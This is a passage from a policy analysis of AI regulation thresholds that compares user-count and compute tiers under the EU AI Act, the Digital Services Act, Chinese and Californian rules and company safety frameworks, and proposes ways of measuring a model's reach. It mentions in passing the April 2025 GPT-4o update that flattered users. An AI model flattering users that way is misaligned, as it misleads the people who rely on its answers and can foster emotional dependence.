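It is less clear whether a popular but unexceptional model could enter the tier. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Reach matters only once a risk meets that condition, as one way the risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. On a literal reading, a model well behind the frontier could mislead 200 million people without posing a systemic risk.

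Other parts of the Act support a broader reading. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model if its capabilities or its impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so impact alone might be enough. Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Recital 111 supports both readings. It first attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", but then also includes a model with a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

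Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. So a designation based on reach alone seems possible, but the company would have a respectable argument against it in court.

The Commission doesn't seem to have publicly designated any model because of its reach. It has at least looked into the idea, since Röttger and colleagues wrote their study for its research service. It may have had little reason to act, because the most popular assistants mostly run on large models that probably exceed the computation threshold anyway.

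The reach criteria would matter most for small models, which can fall well below the compute threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10²³, which is about a fourteenth of the threshold.

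The small open model that matched an older version of GPT-4o in the *Science* persuasion experiments also had 8 billion parameters. If a company put a model like this into a popular app, the model would probably enter the tier only if the Commission designated it. If people downloaded the model and ran it themselves, there might be no registered users to count.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

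The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

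The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in a tier that now has 28 services. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026 (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). That is 3.5 times the threshold for this tier.

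OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million users in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). ChatGPT's extra duties under the Digital Services Act apply from January 2027, about 15 months after that disclosure, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By contrast, OpenAI took about a day to release its sycophantic update to all its users in April 2025.

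Much of the legal debate was about what kind of service ChatGPT is. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web to answer questions. According to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026), OpenAI didn't contest that description.

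In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), the legal scholar Tobias Mast also considers the label defensible. He expects other chatbots with similar search functions to receive it once they have enough users. But he points out that the EU designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, so some of its rules fit a chatbot badly.

The Commission could have considered calling ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this might have had the awkward side effect of protecting OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's answers. Platform laws generally protect companies from liability for content that their users upload, and treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content.

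### What OpenAI will have to do

OpenAI has to assess and reduce the systemic risks that ChatGPT creates, including risks from illegal content and risks to children, physical and mental wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security. These duties cover many of the harms that a large audience could multiply, such as a slant that changes the result of a close election or bad answers to people in a mental-health crisis. They apply regardless of how the model behind ChatGPT scores on capability tests.

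The company must also undergo an independent audit every year, publish a database of the advertisements it runs, report on content moderation twice a year and give vetted researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Mast says missing the deadline wouldn't automatically lead to a penalty, but the Commission does enforce the DSA. Hajdari counts about €870 million in fines by the end of August 2026, including €550 million for AliExpress over illegal and counterfeit goods.

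Access to data could help outsiders study effects that are too small for their own experiments to detect. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks and check whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. The organisation AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers might ask for the results of tests OpenAI has run on its own users, though this right probably wouldn't let them make the company run new ones.

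Other duties are harder to apply to a chatbot. Services in this tier that recommend content must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. On a video site, that could be a list of popular videos. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that ChatGPT could offer a mode that remembers nothing from earlier conversations. But even in that mode, someone may reveal their job, health problems and political views within a single conversation, and the chatbot will use these in its next answer.

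Advertising raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations they want to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should have to publish these hints, because they would show whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations in which people describe health symptoms. OpenAI might reply that the DSA requires it to disclose which groups of people an advertisement targets, and that a conversation topic isn't such a group.

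### Is ordinary conversation covered?

OpenAI's figure of 159 million counts people who used ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations don't involve a search. Stan writes that the DSA should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if they then discuss whom to vote for.

Il Sole 24 Ore notes that the designation refers simply to "ChatGPT", which leaves open whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the whole service or only to its search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission has taken a narrow approach before, designating Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service. They add that chat could still be included, because OpenAI has to assess risks from the search engine's "related systems", which could include the chat function. Mast observed in early September that the Commission hadn't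 published the decision itself.

The narrow reading would be hard to apply because ChatGPT automatically searches the web in some conversations but not others. Two people could ask it the same question about a candidate, and the DSA might cover only the conversation in which it ran a search. The narrow reading would also leave out much of what the persuasion experiments tested, since a chatbot can argue for a policy over several turns without searching.

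An AI system can also come under the DSA through the service that contains it. According to Agence Europe, the Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the law if a company integrated them into a designated service. A Commission source contrasted Grok, which is part of X, with ChatGPT. An assistant inside a large social network might therefore face these duties even if few people used it, because they depend on the network's user count.

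Mast suggests that the EU's two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act covering risks from the model and the DSA covering the service as people use it. If the Commission applies them this way, a company like OpenAI will face one set of duties mainly because of its models' capabilities and another because of its audience. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it could eventually face a third set as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, but those duties are about competition, not safety.

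### China's test of social mobilisation

China's generative AI rules place extra duties on services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Their providers must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By 28 February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed filing, and another 481 applications or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Live products must display the name of their model and their filing or registration number.

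Rules from 2018, before today's chatbots, already applied this test to forums, chat rooms, group chats, live streams and other services that let the public express opinions or could mobilise people to take a particular action. A service also needs a new assessment if a large increase in users significantly changes its influence on opinion or its capacity to mobilise people. Reach is therefore part of the test, but the rules set no fixed number of users and don't require regulators to estimate how many people would act.

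The tests that providers have to pass don't measure mobilisation either. A national standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), took effect in November 2025 and is aimed mainly at services with these attributes. Providers have to sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. At least 90% of the model's sampled output has to be free of 31 types of risk. The model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

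A chatbot could meet all these requirements and still be very good at getting people to sign a petition. CSET also doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

Separate measures on research ethics, in force since March 2026, come closer to regulating persuasion as a capability. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), they require experts to review three kinds of high-risk AI work, including algorithmic models that can guide "social consciousness". Developers may skip this review if they have already completed a filing that included an ethics review.

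### Counting the users of companion chatbots

China uses fixed numbers in its newer rules for "human-like" services. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). Article 2 applies the rules to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction for the public in China (City-Yuwa, 2026, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, Japanese translation).

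Under China's final rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services, a provider must complete a safety assessment before launch and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Both Han Kun and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) give these figures. Major technical changes and risks to national security or the public interest also trigger an assessment. Each assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service, and the provider's safeguards.

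The threshold of 100,000 users is about 0.007% of China's population, whereas the DSA's threshold is about 10% of the EU's. The difference makes some sense, because the Chinese rules deal with harm to individuals, which can be serious even if a service is small. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence, flatter users excessively or manipulate them into decisions that harm their interests. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI, and notify a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger. The largest fine is only 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

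The rules exclude work assistants, customer service and services that answer factual questions. This distinction may be difficult to maintain. GPT-4o was a general assistant, yet many of the people who campaigned to keep it had grown attached to it, and its April 2025 update flattered users in much the way these rules forbid.

### Scale as one of three factors

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, comes closest to putting reach and capability into one set of tiers. It grades risk by where people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is and the scale of its use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Its five levels run from "low" to "extremely serious". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework isn't binding, but that regulators in each sector are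 meant to adapt the grading system for their own rules.

Scale is less prominent in the draft national standard that followed in July 2026. According to China Briefing, developers and operators first classify an application by its setting, task and level of intelligence. They then grade it on how likely and how severe any harm would be, and the strictest applicable grade determines the overall level. Scale is no longer a separate factor in this description, though it could still affect the grade if assessors judge harm to more people to be more severe. National standards of this kind are usually voluntary, but regulators often treat them as a benchmark for binding laws.

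### Safety or political control?

Critics have good reason to see China's mobilisation test as a tool of political control. Sheehan and Singer write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of the country's binding AI rules so far. Concerns such as privacy, discrimination and jobs have mattered less. Even the rules on companion chatbots ban content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or promotes "historical nihilism", a term the Communist Party uses for accounts of the past that it rejects.

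In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online. They were much more likely to delete posts about events that could bring people together in the streets, even when the posts supported the government. This suggests that collective action was a particular concern, and the same concern appears in the wording of the generative AI rules.

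The test also covers lawful protest and doesn't depend on whether an AI deceived anyone. A country that didn't want to give officials power over protest would have to write a much narrower rule.

The criticism applies less to the user thresholds for companion chatbots. Apart from the bans on political content, many of the duties they trigger are about suicide, children and dependence, and similar concerns have led to laws elsewhere. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, for example, requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. It applies to services of any size.

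### Thresholds in California and the UK

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 bases duties on training compute and revenue, not the number of users. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Revenue partly reflects reach, because popular products tend to earn more, but a company could also earn that much from a few large business customers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

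California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. Providers must offer a free tool that helps people check whether their system made an image, video or audio clip. They must also put hidden markers in the content their system makes and give users the option of a visible label. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to August 2026.

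From January 2027, the amendment also requires social networks, search engines and some other platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to show people any standard information attached to a file about its origin. This is one of the few rules that deal with indirect audiences. But it doesn't help with text, so it would have done nothing about the AI-written articles that the Iranian operation placed in real publications.

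Under the UK's 2025 regulations for the Online Safety Act, a social platform enters the top category, which carries the strictest duties, if it has more than 34 million UK users and recommends content to them. If users can also forward or reshare content, the threshold falls to 7 million. The rule applies to platforms, not AI models, but it is a rare example of a law that takes account of how far content can spread as well as how many people use the service.

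The UK has a separate threshold for search engines, also 7 million users. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that AI tools that search more than one website or database count as search services, so a chatbot could meet this threshold.

### Company policies

The best-known policies of the largest AI companies set their tiers by capability, with no threshold for the number of users.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to cover persuasion. The first version, from December 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model at the highest risk level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interests. But the framework rated how strongly a model could affect each person, not how many people would use it.

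In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in the framework. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The reports on covert influence operations come from those investigations.

OpenAI's revised framework focuses on severe harm that is immediate or irreparable. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An assistant that slightly changed the opinions of a hundred million people would rarely cause severe harm under that definition, even if it changed the result of an election.

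Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that would likely cause severe harm at scale. Audience size could affect the expected harm, but the framework doesn't specify one.

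Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't think researchers understood it well enough. Its thresholds at the time were for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that could automate AI research.

Leaving out user numbers makes sense for a start-up, which has no audience to count before release, but less sense for OpenAI, which can be fairly sure that a new default model in ChatGPT will have hundreds of millions of users within days.

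### The EU code of practice

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess four specified risks, which are harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission published the final code in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation just a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework.

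The code defines harmful manipulation partly by its audience, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The second group matters because an operator who persuades a few ministers or central bankers could do a lot of damage while reaching very few people. The code also lists dependence on reach as one of the features that can contribute to a risk being systemic. It requires developers to consider the numbers of business and end users when they look for sources of risk.

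It still sets no number of users at which a duty begins. The safety chapter applies only to models already in the systemic-risk tier, so reach can change what a developer's assessment concludes but not whether the developer has to do one.

The table below compares these rules. The company policies are the versions described above.

| Rule | What is counted | Threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
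| EU AI Act, by computation | Operations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft |
| EU AI Act, by designation | Business and end users, along with five criteria about the model | 10,000 registered business users for presumed high impact; no number for end users | The same, if the Commission designates the model |
| EU code of practice | User numbers, as one possible source of risk | None | Assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation |
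| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Reduce systemic risks, undergo audits, give researchers data |
| China, generative AI services | Capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people | No number | Security assessment and filing |
| China, human-like services | Registered or monthly active users | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | New safety assessment |
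| China, Framework 2.0 | Scale, setting and intelligence | Five risk levels | None, because it isn't binding |
| California, frontier AI law | Operations used in training; revenue | More than 10²⁶; more than $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Monthly visitors or users of an AI system | More than 1 million | Provide a detection tool and labels |
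| California, 2025 amendment | Monthly users of a platform | More than 2 million | Show information about a file's origin |
| UK Online Safety Act, top category | UK users of a platform that recommends content | More than 34 million, or 7 million if users can reshare | Strictest platform duties |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies | Model capabilities | No user threshold | Stronger safeguards |

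## How could an AI system's reach be measured?

A regulator could get a reasonable count of a popular chatbot's users by making the company that runs it report the number every month. It would be much harder to count the people who run a model on their own computers, or the audience of a bot network.

Röttger and colleagues have the most detailed plan, which would use a model's number of direct users as one factor in deciding whether it belongs in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier.

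### A monthly count for each model

Under their plan, anyone who sends more than N requests to a model in a period T counts as a user, whatever the requests are about. They suggest a month for T. They don't choose a value for N, but think it should be above 1, to leave out people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users.

If people log in, the company counts accounts, since most accounts belong to just one person. If they don't, it counts IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. When customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model, the company counts customers rather than requests or access keys, because one customer can have many of both.

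An API customer may be a single researcher or a company whose app has a million users. Röttger and colleagues therefore give the reporting duty to whoever makes a model available to users, whether or not they built it. The app's company would report how many users it has, and the API's owner would report how many customers it has. Each month, the regulator would add up the reports for each model.

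The plan has two thresholds. Providers below a reporting threshold, probably in the thousands of users across all their models, wouldn't have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of providers would still have to. A trigger threshold, probably in the millions, would determine when a model's total number of users is large enough to matter for systemic risk.

They suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either number, because little is known about how many people use each model. Companies publish little that would help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average of 41 out of 100 for transparency, and found that usage after release was among the areas developers disclosed least about.

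The study doesn't settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. The Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry either. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed work on systemic-risk criteria as a low priority for the year.

### Why not use downloads or surveys?

Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded a model, searched for it or mentioned it on social media. Röttger and colleagues reject all these figures because none shows how many people used the model in a particular month. One download might serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers. The figures also don't show when use falls or how much of it is in the EU, and download counts don't exist for models that only their developer can run.

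They reject surveys because people often know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version they are using. Surveys would also have to be large and frequent. A model with a million EU users reaches about 0.2% of the population, so a survey of 10,000 people would find about 22 of them, and its estimate could easily be between 0.6 million and 1.4 million users.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) is more favourable to surveys and says one may be enough to measure the size of a user base. Both views are reasonable, since a survey can give a decent estimate for a popular product, but the AI Act's systemic-risk tier applies to individual models rather than products.

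### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a model called Alder. People can use it in the company's own app, with or without logging in. Other firms can use it through the company's API, and one of them has built a companion app on it. Two outside hosts also offer Alder, Host A through a chat website and Host B by selling API access to developers. A user counts only after making more than four requests in a month, and providers with fewer than 5,000 users don't have to report.

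| Who reports | What they count | Users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's maker | Accounts in its app | 2,000,000 |
| Alder's maker | IP addresses of people who don't log in | 450,000 |
| Alder's maker | API customers | 30,000 |
| Companion app | Accounts | 1,200,000 |
| Host A | Accounts | 400,000 |
| Host B | API customers | 20,000 |
| **Total** | | **4,100,000** |

This total includes some people twice. If 500,000 people use both the maker's app and the companion app, and another 100,000 use both the maker's app and Host A's website, the total is 600,000 too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect, but the effect could be substantial for a model that powers several popular apps.

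The count also leaves other people out. Suppose 600 of Host B's customers run small apps with 1,000 users each. None of these apps has to report, so the regulator counts 600 customers instead of 600,000 people. If the 450,000 IP addresses belong to 600,000 people, the count misses another 150,000. The true number of users is then about 4.25 million (4.1 million − 600,000 + 750,000).

The total is nearly right only because the errors happen to cancel. Its accuracy also depends on every large provider reporting. If the companion app's owner didn't report because it didn't realise the rule applied, the total would fall to 2.9 million, and Alder would stay below a trigger of 3 million.

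Someone who sends three requests in the maker's app and three on Host A's website wouldn't count, because neither company has a record of more than four requests from that person.

### What companies' own counts are worth

The Commission already uses companies' own counts to decide which services exceed the DSA's 45 million-user threshold (Euronews, 2025). The results have been mixed. Pornhub declared 33 million users in February 2023, according to Agence Europe, but the Commission now lists it as "above 45" million, a figure the Commission determined itself. Anthropic gives no number for its services, saying only that they were "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

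Companies and regulators can also disagree about which users to count. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own products alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part of the business makes it a platform under the DSA. Zalando claimed about 30 million users for that part, while the Commission counted all 83 million. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) explains that Zalando couldn't show which visitors had been exposed to the other sellers' products, so the Commission was allowed to count everyone.

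A similar rule could help with chatbots that switch between models automatically. If a company couldn't show which of its users had used a model, the regulator could count all of them, which would give the company a good reason to keep better records. Current public figures don't separate users by model. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2026, regardless of which models answered them.

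More accurate counting can conflict with privacy. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2023), the Commission's guidance says companies should count a person who uses several devices as one user. But Simmons & Simmons' *EU Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that the same guidance doesn't allow companies to track people to avoid double counting.

User counts can be imprecise without tracking. Duck.ai, for example, gives people anonymous access to popular chatbots. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* uses survey data to estimate that Duck.ai had 0.6 million monthly EU users in the period to June 2026. The margin of error is 618,000, which is larger than the estimate.

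IP addresses are probably a worse way to count users than Röttger and colleagues suggest. They mention that one person may use several addresses, which makes the count too high. But hundreds or thousands of people can also share one address, especially on mobile networks, which makes it too low. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* that only 1% to 3% of active addresses of the older, more widely shared type were shared on this scale, but they produced 25% to 54% of that type's traffic, depending on the country. Traffic isn't a count of people, but a chatbot that doesn't require a login could have far more users than addresses, and the size of the error would vary between countries.

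### People outside the count

Because Röttger and colleagues leave out indirect exposure, their count misses the audience of every bot network. The DSA does count people who only view posts on a platform, even if they never register. This works because a platform can count its own visitors. To count only those who saw AI-made posts, it would have to know which posts were AI-made. Otherwise it would be in Zalando's position, and the regulator would have to choose between counting all its users and counting none.

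Models with open weights, which anyone can download, create another gap. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company hosting such a model still receives and processes usage data. But people can also run the model on their own hardware, where collecting data at scale would be difficult. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who host a model only for themselves, because they don't expect these users to make much difference to a threshold in the millions.

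That is probably right for hobbyists, but less so for apps that run a small model on people's phones. A million people could use one without sending any requests to a server. The app's maker would know how many people had installed it, but could count their requests only by making the app report their use. People may have chosen the app to avoid that kind of reporting.

Both gaps apply in the case that matters most for propaganda, where an operator runs a bot network with a downloaded model. There is no host to report usage, and the people who read the bots' posts aren't direct users. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help, because the count would still be zero.

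### Heavy users and new versions

The plan treats someone who asks five questions a month the same as someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour every day. Suppose two apps have a million users each, and so have the same reach under the plan. If people spend five minutes a month on the first app and 30 hours a month on the second, the monthly totals are about 83,000 hours and 30 million hours. The second app takes up 360 times as much of people's time.

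Frequent updates can also distort the user count for each version of a model. Suppose 4 million people each send eight requests a month, and the company replaces the model halfway through, so each version gets four requests from each person. If a person counts as a user of a version only after sending it more than four requests, neither version has any users.

The regulator could avoid this by counting closely related versions together, but would then need a rule for when a changed model counts as new. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, has published a separate study on that question. Even then, a monthly count would be too slow for some updates. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week, before the first monthly report would have arrived.

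### What else could companies report?

Several other measures could fill some of these gaps. Each has its own problems.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How someone could game it | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The app's company | Stop the clock after a few idle seconds | Low, if the company reports only totals |
| Share of users who rely on the system for news or advice | The app's company; pollsters | Define "news" or "advice" narrowly | High for sorting conversations, low for surveys |
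| Accounts an agent can post from | The agent's provider; platforms | Divide the accounts between several agents | Moderate, because it links accounts to their owners |
| People an agent can contact without approval | The agent's provider; email and messaging services | Ask the user for blanket approval once | High, if providers compare address books |
| Audience on other platforms | Platforms | Spread posts across platforms, or buy fake views | Moderate to high, if companies match accounts or text |

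Time spent would be the easiest measure to add, because companies already know when people send messages. China's rules for companion chatbots require safety assessments to cover usage time. But total hours can mislead, since a programmer who uses an assistant all day may never hear its views on politics. The number of people who spend more than, say, two hours a day in conversation would be more useful, particularly for assessing emotional dependence.

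How much people rely on a system for news or advice is more relevant to its influence over their opinions. A company could estimate this by having software sort conversations by topic, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for some sensitive subjects. People might reasonably object if a regulator required this for their political and medical questions. Stein and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead study anonymised conversations from people who agree to share them, but those people may differ from people who don't. Surveys seem better here, because people can usually say whether they ask a chatbot about the news, even if they don't know which model they use.

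The number of people who use an agent can be a very poor measure of its reach. Suppose 10,000 people use an agent that can read their address books, each with 300 contacts. If users have to approve every message, the agent can contact nobody on its own. If it can send messages without approval, it could contact 3 million people, or fewer if the address books overlap.

This is the maximum an agent could do, and most agents would never come near it, but the provider can lower it in advance. If each agent could write to no more than five new people a day without approval, the 10,000 agents could together contact at most 50,000 new people a day. A similar figure for public posting would need to include each account's followers as well as the number of accounts.

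Stein and colleagues also suggest that the developers of AI applications report how much their systems use tools such as web browsers, though some may consider the details commercially sensitive. They want agents to carry identifiers that show when people are dealing with an agent and which developer is responsible for it. Platforms could use these identifiers to count an agent's audience, but propagandists would remove them from their own agents.

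Audience data from platforms is the only measure in the table that would cover a bot network running on a downloaded model, and only after someone had found the network. Matching posts to a developer's records would also require companies to share information about what particular customers wrote, which is easier to justify in an investigation than as a monthly routine.

### Forecasting reach before release

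A new model has no users to count, so anyone who wants reach to affect its tier before release has to forecast it. Waiting for the figures can take a long time, even if the audience is growing quickly. ChatGPT's search feature had 11.2 million monthly EU users in the figures for October 2024 and 41.3 million in those for March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The March figure was still just below the DSA's threshold, and the next one, for the six months to September 2025, was 120.4 million.

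Part of the delay comes from averaging. Suppose a service has 20 million users in one month and gains 10 million in each of the next five. By the time its six-month average reaches 45 million, it already has 70 million users. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would reduce this delay but not remove it.

Even a company's own forecasts can be badly wrong. OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but was only approaching that number in late July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). Growth then sped up, and ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months, IT之家 reported in November (2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*). A company that wanted to avoid extra duties would also have a reason to forecast too low.

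The forecast is much easier when a new model replaces an old one in an existing product. If a chatbot has 100 million users and its company plans to make the new model the default for all of them, last month's user count is a good estimate of the new model's reach. New products are harder to forecast because they may attract almost nobody or millions of people within weeks.

Before a full release, a developer could limit a model's audience instead of predicting it. It could open the model to 100,000 people, measure how they use it, and ask for permission to expand. OpenAI could do the same with a small share of ChatGPT's users. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because it can't cap the number of users or take back the copies if its forecast was too low.

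## How could reach and capability be combined in one set of tiers?

A regulator could base tiers on capability alone, let either capability or reach put a system in the top tier, multiply the two into one score, or keep two separate sets of tiers with different duties. Separate sets work best for most systems, because a dangerous model with few users needs different safeguards from a chatbot with modest capabilities and a huge audience. None of the four designs does much about a propagandist who runs a downloaded model.

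### Four designs, four systems

The comparison below uses four invented systems. The capability score, from 0 to 100, represents how well a model does on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

| System | Capability score | Monthly direct users |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that a few research firms use | 90 | 5,000 |
| Mid-range chatbot | 40 | 100 million |
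| Companion app | 25 | 200,000, for about 30 hours each |
| Open-weight model behind a network of 5,000 fake accounts | 30 | None counted, because the operator runs it privately |

The capability-only design puts a system in the top tier if its capability score is 80 or more. The either-or design adds any system with at least 50 million monthly users. In the multiplied-score design, the regulator multiplies a system's capability score by its number of users, and the top tier starts at 1 billion. All three designs give every top-tier system the same duties and put all other systems in an ordinary tier.

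With separate tiers for capability and reach, a capability score of 80 triggers tests for dangerous capabilities and protection against theft. Reaching 50 million users triggers audits for political bias, monitoring for harm, data access for outside researchers, and a trial of each update on a small share of users first. A lower reach tier starts at 1 million users or 5 million hours of conversation a month and requires only monitoring and incident reports.

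| System | Capability only | Either-or | Multiplied score | Two ladders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Top | Top | Ordinary (looks wrong) | Capability duties |
| Mid-range chatbot | Ordinary (looks wrong) | Top, with some unsuitable duties | Top, with some unsuitable duties | Upper reach duties |
| Companion app | Ordinary (looks wrong) | Ordinary (looks wrong) | Ordinary (looks wrong) | Lower reach duties |
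| Model behind the bot network | Ordinary (misses the campaign) | Ordinary (misses the campaign) | Ordinary (misses the campaign) | No duties (misses the campaign) |

Defenders of capability-only tiers would accept most of the first column, because they want regulators to concentrate on a few systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports using training computation as a stand-in for capability, with a threshold that rises over time so that it only ever covers a few frontier systems.

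During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies large AI models, proposed nearly the opposite. Its upper tier depended on a model's demonstrated impact on society, which regulators might measure by counting paying customers, queries or users of all the apps built on it. The frontier model with 5,000 users would probably have had only disclosure duties. The final law instead used computation as its default criterion (Stanford CRFM, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, 2024).

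The either-or design covers both the frontier model and the popular chatbot, but it imposes the same requirements on both. The chatbot's maker has to guard its model against theft, even if anyone can download a better one. The frontier developer has to audit the political slant of a tool that 5,000 researchers use for chemistry. A rule that required both high capability and a large audience would be worse, since it would cover neither system.

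### Why not multiply?

Multiplying capability by number of users badly underrates the frontier model. The model scores 90 × 5,000, or 450,000, while the companion app scores 25 × 200,000, or 5 million. The app ranks higher because it has 40 times as many users, which outweighs the frontier model's capability score being 3.6 times as high.

Using the logarithm of the user count would shrink the gap. The frontier model would then score 333 (90 × 3.7) and the popular chatbot 320 (40 × 8). But which one scores higher depends on how the testers number their scale. If the same scale ran from 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, the chatbot would score 1,120 and the frontier model 703. A model with a single user, such as one a developer is still testing in-house, would score zero on either scale, although a thief could still copy it.

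Multiplying reach by capability makes sense when both are measured in real units. The formula for people affected multiplies the size of an audience by a measured change in beliefs or behaviour, so it can compare the political influence of two chatbots, but not political influence with the danger of a pathogen.

### Matching the duty to the harm

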